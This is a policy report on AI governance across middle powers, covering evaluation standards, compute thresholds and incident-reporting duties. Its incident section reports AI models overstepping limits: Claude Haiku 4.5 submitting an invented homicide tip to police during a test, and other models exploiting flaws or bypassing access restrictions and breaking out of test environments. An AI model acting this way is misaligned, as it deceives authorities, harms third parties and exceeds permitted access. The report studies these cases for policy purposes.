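If disagreement among many governments were the main obstacle to a shared pass mark, some would probably have set their own. Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules in their August 2026 study of twenty middle powers. The twenty include every member of the Network except the United States.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, databases of laws and ministry websites until 30 July 2026. They found 101 relevant documents, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They sorted the provisions by whether they dealt with assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or reporting incidents, and recorded where a country had none. An outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

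Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on evaluation, 136 in all. Only six of these provisions were in binding law. Ninety allowed companies to assess their own work, and 30 allowed or required an independent tester. Some allowed both. Another 23 set up an institute, a testing program or something similar without requiring any particular test.

Very few provisions defined a pass mark. Most named a type of test, such as safety testing, but not the benchmark or the result that would count as failure. Only two provisions in the sample called for studies of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and only four called for tests of whether people can stop or override a system.

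Eleven of the jurisdictions had an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. UK AISI has some of the world's most experienced testers, yet it tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

The study contradicts itself on South Korea. Its abstract says developers have no binding duty outside the EU to evaluate their models, but its chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of Korea's AI law as a binding duty. The text of the law supports the abstract. Article 30 allows the science ministry to support voluntary testing and certification. It also says companies should try to have high-impact AI, such as systems for medical devices or hiring, tested or certified before they provide it, but there is no penalty if they don't.

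Another article of the Korean law does require developers of very large models to assess and reduce the models' risks, which they could hardly do without some testing. But only the EU explicitly requires developers to test their most capable models and can fine them if they don't, though it doesn't require an outside tester.

The sample is not representative. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read, and they left out Saudi Arabia. They also excluded defence and national security, where a government might have secret rules for testing dangerous capabilities. Their categories draw on EU law, which partly explains why the EU does so well. The number of provisions is also a poor guide to how strong they are.

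A government can also have more power than its written laws give it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Such pressure may work well on a Japanese company that needs the ministry's goodwill, but it would probably work less well on a developer in California.

### Whether numbers are the obstacle

The study suggests that shrinking the Network from ten members to three would not remove the obstacles to agreeing on a pass mark. Britain, Canada and Japan could each set one on its own, but they have not done so. They lack the legal power to enforce it, may not want to drive away developers, or don't yet trust the tests enough to base a decision on them. That distrust is reasonable, given how often automated graders and human reviewers disagreed.

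Having more members has helped the Network's work on testing methods more than it has hurt. The extra members caught grading errors in their own languages, and the lack of an Indian institute was a greater handicap than an eleventh participant would have been. But the Network's record does not prove that any large group could agree. Most of its members are American allies, and agreement is easy when the guidance is not binding and no developer has to change a model because of it.

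The joint exercises also avoided the question of access, because the models that the Network named were all open-weight and any member could download them without permission. But before a frontier model is released, testers can examine it only if the developer provides it. British testers were able to examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch because Anthropic gave them access. A few companies in the United States and China make that decision for frontier models, and the two governments can put pressure on them.

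Few governments can impose consequences on a frontier developer, either. The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users' access to a model within hours. China has similar power over its own companies, and the EU can fine developers that want European customers. If these three agreed on a pass mark, most developers would have to take it seriously, whatever other governments in the Network thought. They have not agreed, and China does not belong to the Network, where the other two discuss testing methods.

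The number of members could matter more if they ever began to negotiate a pass mark. Each government would then know which companies were likely to fail, and governments with a domestic developer might argue for a test that their own company could pass. Ten members would probably have more such companies to protect than three. The Network has not faced this problem so far, because nothing happens to a model that does badly.

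## Do compute thresholds still work when many countries train models?

Regulators can't test every model, or test any model before it exists, so legislators in the EU, California and South Korea use training compute to decide which developers need watching. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, because it has to book the chips. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a threshold spares small firms. At the price South Korea's science ministry pays for its teams' chips, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $20 million in computing time, and one at California's threshold of 10^26 would cost about $200 million.

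Any country with a national model program can afford the smaller sum. As more of them spend it, a compute threshold meant for a handful of companies may cover too many models, or developers may build capable models just below it.

### How to count the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how its parameters should change. This gives a simple estimate:

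training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and another two trillion tokens would take the model over it. Switzerland's Apertus is close to this example, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

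Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their parts. For these, the formula needs the active parameters, the ones that do some work on a given token. Solar Open, the Korean company Upstage's entry in the first round of the national contest, has 102 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion at a time. Upstage trained it on about 20 trillion tokens:

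6 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who mistakenly used all 102 billion parameters in the calculation would get 1.2 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was over the EU's threshold, when its training compute is about a seventh of the threshold.

Outsiders often lack one of the two numbers needed to calculate a model's training compute. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in its *AI Models* database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

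Developers can count the operations they use in training much more accurately than outsiders can estimate them, but regulators have to rely on the figures developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU's AI Act nor the American executive order that once set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations created an independent technical way to check those figures.

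### Three laws, two thresholds

| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Further conditions | None, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception | Annual revenue above $500 million for the full set of duties | Cutting-edge technology, and a risk of broad and serious harm to life, safety or basic rights |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework | Assess and reduce risks over the model's lifetime, prepare for safety incidents, send the results to the science minister |
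| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model is a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute threshold counts as evidence of them. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so a developer cannot exempt its model by showing that it is harmless.

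South Korea's safety duties apply to a model's developer only if the model meets all three conditions, according to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). BSA is a software industry association, and the document is its response to a draft ministry notice on how companies should carry out those duties.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in South Korea or abroad met the law's three conditions. Yet Epoch AI had estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the Korean threshold. Either the ministry did not accept such estimates or it thought Grok-3 failed one of the other two conditions. The ministry also promised not to investigate or punish anyone for at least a year. With no models covered, the law provides little evidence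 on whether compute thresholds work.

Most other governments have not set a compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 middle-power jurisdictions they studied define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI. In 15 of these, a model is covered if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also use a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and can designate individual models. South Korea also considers how people use the model. Switzerland, which has a national model, has no such definition.

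A developer in Japan or India therefore has to check whether a term like "generative AI" covers its product, and it almost certainly does. But the answer rarely matters, because only five binding instruments in the sample define the models they govern.

A Korean team that used its state-provided chips for six months on a single training run could exceed the EU's threshold. Because of these differences, it would then have systemic-risk duties in the EU if it offered the model there, but no such duties in South Korea, where the state had paid for the chips.

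Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name a threshold. Those four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a 1,000-fold difference.

### Where the new models come from

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a range for the number of models that would exceed each threshold. If the paper's assumptions hold, each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

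| Threshold | End of 2026, median | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if AI investment levels off and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads to more developers. The two projections for the end of 2026 are close, but both extend the same historical trends, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

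The best public count is too old to settle the matter. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. Epoch also found 22 other models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Developers would have had to release 44 more models above the threshold in about 18 months, roughly twice the earlier pace, to reach Kumar and Manning's median of 77 by the end of 2026. That is plausible, given how quickly training runs are growing.

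The forecasts look less accurate for models above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about ten such models by the start of 2026, but only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates that high on the list. Epoch separately estimates Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knows of. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate, and some of them may also be above 10^26. As developers publish less, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether either forecast was right.

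What counts as one model is also unclear. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions its developer builds on it as one model, but a regulator might count them separately. When the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, OpenAI had published the required summary of training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that the omission could be legitimate if Sol is a version of Luna that isn't different enough to count as a separate model.

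New countries account for little of the growth so far. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 26 come from American companies and four from Chinese ones. The other three are two versions of Mistral Large and a model from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together built 19 of the 33. In a chart by Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models.

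National programs could add more models from now on, but probably only a minority of those that cross the thresholds. Suppose ten national developers each release one model above 10^25 FLOP a year in 2027 and 2028, which would be a big improvement on their record. Those 20 models would be less than a quarter of the 88 that Kumar and Manning's median projection adds over the same two years. Few if any would reach 10^26 FLOP, since a Korean team would need more than three years on its current state-provided chips to do so.

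More models are crossing compute thresholds mainly because everybody's training runs are getting bigger. In Epoch AI's median projection, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, while the number of notable models released grows by 18 per cent. Even if no new country trained a model, existing developers' ordinary products would soon exceed a threshold that once covered only their best ones.

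### Fixed and moving thresholds

A regulator that doesn't want to supervise hundreds of models can raise the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the AI Act gives no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly.

The threshold could also be tied to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady workload that a small office could manage. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If frontier compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later.

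The choice of threshold determines which national models are covered. The EU's fixed threshold covers Mistral Large 2, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and probably Aramco's model, at 1.1 × 10^25, if their developers offer them in Europe. Apertus and Solar Open are below it. A moving threshold of 5 × 10^25 or a fixed one of 10^26 would cover none of the four.

These programs would also struggle to catch up with a moving threshold. The South Korean government increased each team's chips by about 30 per cent between the first and second halves of 2026. That is about 70 per cent a year, far below fivefold growth.

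A compute threshold that rises with the largest models works for dangers that come only from the newest capabilities, which nobody has had time to study. A trailing model can do little that a leading model did not do a year earlier, and by then researchers know more about what can go wrong. But a rising threshold works less well for dangers that do not depend on what other models can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one, and its next version could fall outside the rules even if it is more dangerous.

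A threshold that moves with the largest training runs is also hard to apply. Companies keep the size of those runs secret, so a developer in Seoul might not know whether the rules covered its model until after it had paid for the training. And a company that trained an enormous model would raise the threshold, exempting its smaller competitors from the rules.

### Capable models below the threshold

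A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 after just over two years at the slowest of these rates, or after about seven months at the fastest.

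The range is too wide to use for setting a schedule for lowering the threshold. Even at the slow rate, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same capabilities, but they would have to raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable. This conflict would exist even if every developer in the world were American.

Efficiency matters more as the number of national programs grows, because it determines what their limited chips can produce. If efficiency improves at the slow rate, then in less than two years the 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP that a Korean team could use in six months would achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP now. But the team would have to learn the leaders' techniques, and the leaders do not publish all of them.

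Developers can also build a capable model with less compute through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. The EU counts the compute used to generate this training data, but the amount is modest. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 500 billion active parameters can generate a trillion tokens with about 10^24 FLOP. The new model's own training does not include the far larger run that made the stronger model capable.

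The laws of the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But the published number of training tokens leaves out these attempts, so outsiders who use the simple formula will underestimate the total compute. Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of skill in maths, coding or hacking to a model that was already finished. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty has a separate limit that would ban more than 10^23 FLOP of training on top of an existing model, a tenth of its limit for a complete run.

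Developers can also spend compute on inference, which means running a trained model. A model that reasons at length or tries a problem many times often does better than one that answers at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the former American one ignore inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference.

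That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, and it requires extra computation every time the model is used. A company with millions of customers may find it cheaper to train a better model once, but an intelligence service that wants to break into one particular network can let a weaker model try all week. Inference is therefore a more serious gap in compute thresholds for a small number of valuable and possibly dangerous tasks than for a national chatbot.

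### Who answers for a modified model?

A national program that builds on a downloaded model, as K2 Think's developers did, may use very little compute of its own, even though the resulting model benefits from all the training the original developer did.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, which leaves room for judgement.

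South Korea's draft notice would be stricter on companies that modify models. According to BSA, it counts all training compute, including fine-tuning, and makes a company responsible for all the duties if its "substantial modification" brings a model under the law. The draft doesn't define "substantial".

Suppose a team downloads a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 6 × 10^24 of its own, taking the total to 1.01 × 10^26. In the EU, the team does not become a provider, because it used only 6 per cent as much compute as the original training, and the duties stay with the original developer. In California, the team is not a frontier developer, because it did not use 10^26 FLOP itself. Under the Korean draft, if the other two conditions apply, the team is responsible for everything, including risks from the original training, and the original developer has no duties.

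BSA objects that this puts the whole burden on the party that knows least about how the model was built. It proposes that modifiers answer only for the risks their own changes create. BSA is not neutral, since it represents companies that sell models and companies that adapt them, and it wants the ministry to postpone the notice. But the objection is a good one, because an Indian or Emirati team working on a Chinese model has no access to the model's training data or internal test results.

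The EU's one-third rule has its own weakness, because a company that strips out a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning would normally not take on a provider's duties. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, but it can't control what people do with copies on their own machines. If the developer has no business in Europe, the Commission may also struggle to enforce the rules against it.

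### What could replace or supplement a threshold

Legislators could regulate models based on what they can do. EU law already allows this, since a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a systemic risk whatever its compute. But somebody has to test the model first, and competent testers can get different scores for the same model. A capability rule also takes effect only after the developer has finished training. Compute is more useful as a first filter for deciding who must run the tests. Legislators can then use the results to decide what else the developer has to do.

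Designation can cover models that a compute threshold misses. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the kind of data the model handles and how many people use it. Under the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive, so the Commission could designate a small model that a national program had trained to act on its own.

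*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins. Its training used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, but a model that can design useful proteins may also help design harmful ones. The harder part of the argument is showing that ESM3 is general-purpose, since it can't do ordinary language tasks such as writing an email. If it isn't, the Commission cannot designate it under these rules, however dangerous it may be.

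Designation depends on an official noticing the model and building a case. That process is manageable for a few unusual models but would be slow for dozens. Designation also comes too late for an open-weight model, which people will have downloaded by the time the Commission decides.

A third approach is to regulate the developer. California does this in part by reserving its full set of duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Company-wide rules avoid arguments about which versions count as separate models, and they can cover models that the company uses only internally. But a revenue threshold could miss a state-backed laboratory that spends billions of dollars of public money and earns nothing.

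Chips would be a better measure. *How to Catch a GPU* lists proposals, including Miotti's and Aguirre's, to limit how many operations a computing cluster can perform each second. Depending on which of these two proposals is used, clusters would need licensing or monitoring above 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second, and would be banned above 10^19 or 10^20. A Korean team's 1,000 B200 chips can perform about 2 × 10^18. Both proposals would therefore allow the team's cluster but require it to be licensed or monitored, even though the team's models are far below California's threshold. Both would ban the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

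A rule based on chips would cover distillation, reinforcement learning and inference, since all three need hardware. But it would require far more intrusive inspection than counting the operations in one training run, and ordinary cloud providers would need exemptions. It would also eventually fail if efficiency kept improving. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and no government can find all the places where someone might do it.

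## Will more countries share information about AI incidents?

Regulators who can't find every dangerous training run have to rely on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. Few countries require developers to do this, and no treaty obliges governments to warn one another about an AI accident. Sharing incident reports among more countries could help, since each may notice failures that the others missed, but each additional government that receives confidential information might also leak it.

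### The four parts of a reporting duty

A law on incident reporting must specify who receives reports, which events must be reported, how soon, and what happens if a report is not made. Schwab and colleagues treat all four as necessary, because a duty that lacks any of them cannot be enforced. Without a deadline, for example, a developer that has kept quiet for three months can say it is still investigating. The EU's data protection law has all four. An organisation that loses personal data has 72 hours to notify a named authority, which can fine it for failing to do so.

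Most rules on AI incidents have gaps.

| | Who hears | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
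| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million, for large developers |
| South Korea, for financial companies | The financial supervisor | An AI incident that could spread through the financial system | "Immediately", with no set period | None |
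| India, for cyber incidents | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | Cyberattacks, including those that use AI | 6 hours | None in the AI guidance |

The EU and California make the company that built the model responsible for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act sets no deadline in days for these models, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

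California's law, SB 53, sets a higher bar for most kinds of harm. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Deception by a model can count as an incident even if it harms no one, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments as recipients.

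Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither law has a general duty to report near misses. They also found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count, or to speed up a report when the harm would be irreversible.

South Korea's provisions for reporting AI incidents are in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, separate from its AI law. These guidelines are the most demanding in the study on near misses, because they ask companies to report as soon as they think an incident may occur. In late July 2026 the science ministry was still consulting on its draft notice for developers of very large models, which Schwab and colleagues think may close part of the gap in the law. Even if the final notice requires reporting, it may produce few reports, because the ministry believed in January that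 no model met the law's conditions.

India mostly uses reporting channels it built for other purposes. Its five provisions cover public authorities, suppliers, online platforms and companies that use AI, but not model developers. The lack of penalties is partly deliberate. India's 2025 guidelines propose a national incident database that companies could report to without fear of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure.

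### Countries that do not require reports

Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions and found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting duty. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE have none. France and Germany have only the duties from EU law, so ten of the twenty have no duty of their own.

Some of these governments have written many AI rules, but few or none on incidents. The UAE has 32 provisions in the study, none of them on incidents. Britain has 44 and Australia has 45, with two each on incidents. Israel has only eight provisions, but three cover incidents.

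Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only six give a deadline in hours or days. Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those come from EU law, and the other is a Brazilian rule about generative AI in the courts. Nine provisions apply to the companies that provide AI models or systems, but only three of the nine are binding and in force, all in the EU. (California is outside the study, which leaves out American and Chinese rules.)

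Several governments in the sample are paying for a model without legally requiring its developer to report failures to them. Canada, Switzerland and the UAE have no reporting duty, India's provisions don't cover developers, South Korea's cover only financial companies, and Japan's cover public bodies and their suppliers. A ministry may still hear about a failure through a funding contract or because its officials talk to the developer every week. But that depends on the people involved, and officials in other countries can't count on it.

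Eight of the 27 provisions send AI incident reports through existing channels for financial crime, cyberattacks, data breaches or online safety. This is quick to set up because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But these channels keep their original reporting triggers, so an AI incident that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may not require a report, however serious it is.

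None of the provisions creates a body to combine reports from different providers. Suppose hospitals in four countries use medical assistants built on the same open-weight model, and each assistant once recommends the same wrong dose. Each hospital sees one odd mistake. Only someone with all four reports would suspect the underlying model. National programs that start from a downloaded model, as K2 Think did with Qwen, make such shared faults more likely.

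### How many channels, and how many secrets

If every pair of countries has its own channel for incident reports, n countries need

n(n − 1)/2

channels. That is one for two countries, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. With a central hub, they need only n, one for each country. A twenty-first country would add 20 direct channels but only one connection to a hub.

The direct channels are less of a burden than this suggests, because most countries have few incidents to report. If only s of the n countries host developers whose incidents others need to hear about, the number of useful channels is

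s(s − 1)/2 + s(n − s)

Twenty countries with two such hosts would need 37 connections. If national model programs turned five more of those countries into hosts, the group would need 112. A hub would need 20 connections in both cases, and it could also spot the wrong dose in four countries.

A hub does not make anyone more willing to report. An account of how a model broke out of a test environment can help someone else's model do the same. If each government that receives such a report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 2 per cent with two governments to 18 per cent with twenty. A hub that forwards every report to every government doesn't reduce this risk, and it gives spies a single place to look. A hub can reduce the risk by sending the details only to governments that need them and a short warning to the rest.

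Governments may also keep quiet to spare a domestic developer embarrassment. Reporting can have damaging consequences, too. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new Covid variant, Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. In AI, an American order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 after Amazon researchers reported on Fable 5's safeguards. A company that saw this happen to a competitor might hesitate to disclose problems with its own model.

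Mengesha adds that companies dislike committing in advance to how they will respond to a warning, because staying vague helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. They also have a reason to free-ride on other companies' preparations, since keeping staff on standby is expensive.

### The false police tip

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

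Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the public two days later. The police therefore learned where the tip came from 81 days after Claude sent it, and Anthropic had been unaware of it for the first 72. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

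The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Other models ran commands on a server through a software flaw or bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the affected websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials in other countries could read the public version on 9 October.

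The false tip would probably not have triggered a report under any of the four sets of rules in the table. It injured nobody and did no serious damage, and Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because most deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. Regulators who want earlier reports would have to require companies to look for incidents as well as report them.

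Even a company that tries to search thoroughly can miss incidents. In July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began the search that found three break-ins by its models. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while preparing material for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found those transcripts and then a fourth case, from January. A search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

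All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, with the same mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Any other company that used this partner would have wanted to know. OpenAI's public statement had prompted Anthropic's search without government help. Publication reaches every country at once and needs no channels between them, so governments mainly need a private system for incidents too dangerous to publish.

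### Weaknesses in encryption

One such case came up a few months later, on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

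*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Axios that the private talks began in the summer. The government asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard from its American partner, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

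| When | Who heard | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| 2 December | The public | The NSA, which gave no details of the discoveries |
| By 3 December | The NCSC | Its American partner, through classified channels |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Britain got the news through an intelligence partnership that dates from the 1940s. No one has said that its safety institute or its membership of the Network played a part. The NCSC then issued its own advice, which referred to the American advisory. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, also called for a quick switch to quantum-safe encryption. That does not show whether the BSI had a private briefing or had only read the public warning.

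There were good reasons to tell few people. The weaknesses affect algorithms still in use, and naming them would show attackers where to look. American intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work. Briefing all ten members of the Network, let alone the 38 founding members of WAICO, would have been much riskier than briefing Britain.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which secrecy made it hard for even cybersecurity experts to tell how serious the threat was. On Monday Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. On Wednesday the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to switch to those standards immediately, while a joint statement by American agencies described no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. On Thursday the NCSC's chief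 technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

The warning was still useful because people could act on it without knowing the flaw. A bank in Seoul and a ministry in Paris could follow the same advice to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Governments can share a remedy much more widely than the weakness it repairs. But there may be no remedy to share yet if a new model shows an unexpected ability to deceive its testers.

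The encryption discovery was a hazard rather than an incident in the OECD's terms, because it had harmed nobody. None of the duties in the table clearly covers it. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and those summaries might have included the discovery. The companies chose to tell the US government, which decided which other governments to tell.

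### Why countries report nuclear accidents

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April. By then, radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats were questioning Soviet officials. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now has more than 120 parties.

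Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a country has to notify the IAEA and any state that the accident might affect. This applies when released radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The notice is due "forthwith", and there is no fine for failing to send one, so the convention lacks two of the four parts that Schwab and colleagues consider necessary: a set period and a penalty. It still works reasonably well for large accidents because other countries can detect them, and a government that keeps quiet will probably have to explain itself within days.

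A country may not admit to an accident even after others detect it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear complex is located, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility. The amounts over Europe were too small to threaten health, so the convention may not have required a report.

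AI incidents are much harder for outsiders to detect than nuclear accidents. A government might notice an attack on its own networks, but no monitor in Sweden would detect that a model in a Californian data centre had tried to copy itself. This supports national penalties and whistleblower protection more than it supports copying the nuclear convention as it stands.

The International Nuclear Event Scale is easier to borrow. It runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, the rating of Chernobyl and Fukushima, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Mengesha points out that a shared vocabulary lets people interpret a report quickly, without arguing about definitions during a crisis. The scale also covers near misses by rating how many safeguards failed. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel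 of the reactor's lid, leaving a thin lining. No radiation escaped, but the event rated a 3.

An AI scale could similarly give a high rating to an agent that broke out of a test and reached a real company's network, even if it did no damage. Such a scale would be harder to agree on than the nuclear one because AI can do many unrelated kinds of harm, with no common unit like those used for radiation doses. Mengesha gives the example of psychological harm that builds up slowly in vulnerable users, which has no obvious moment when a report would be due.

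### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

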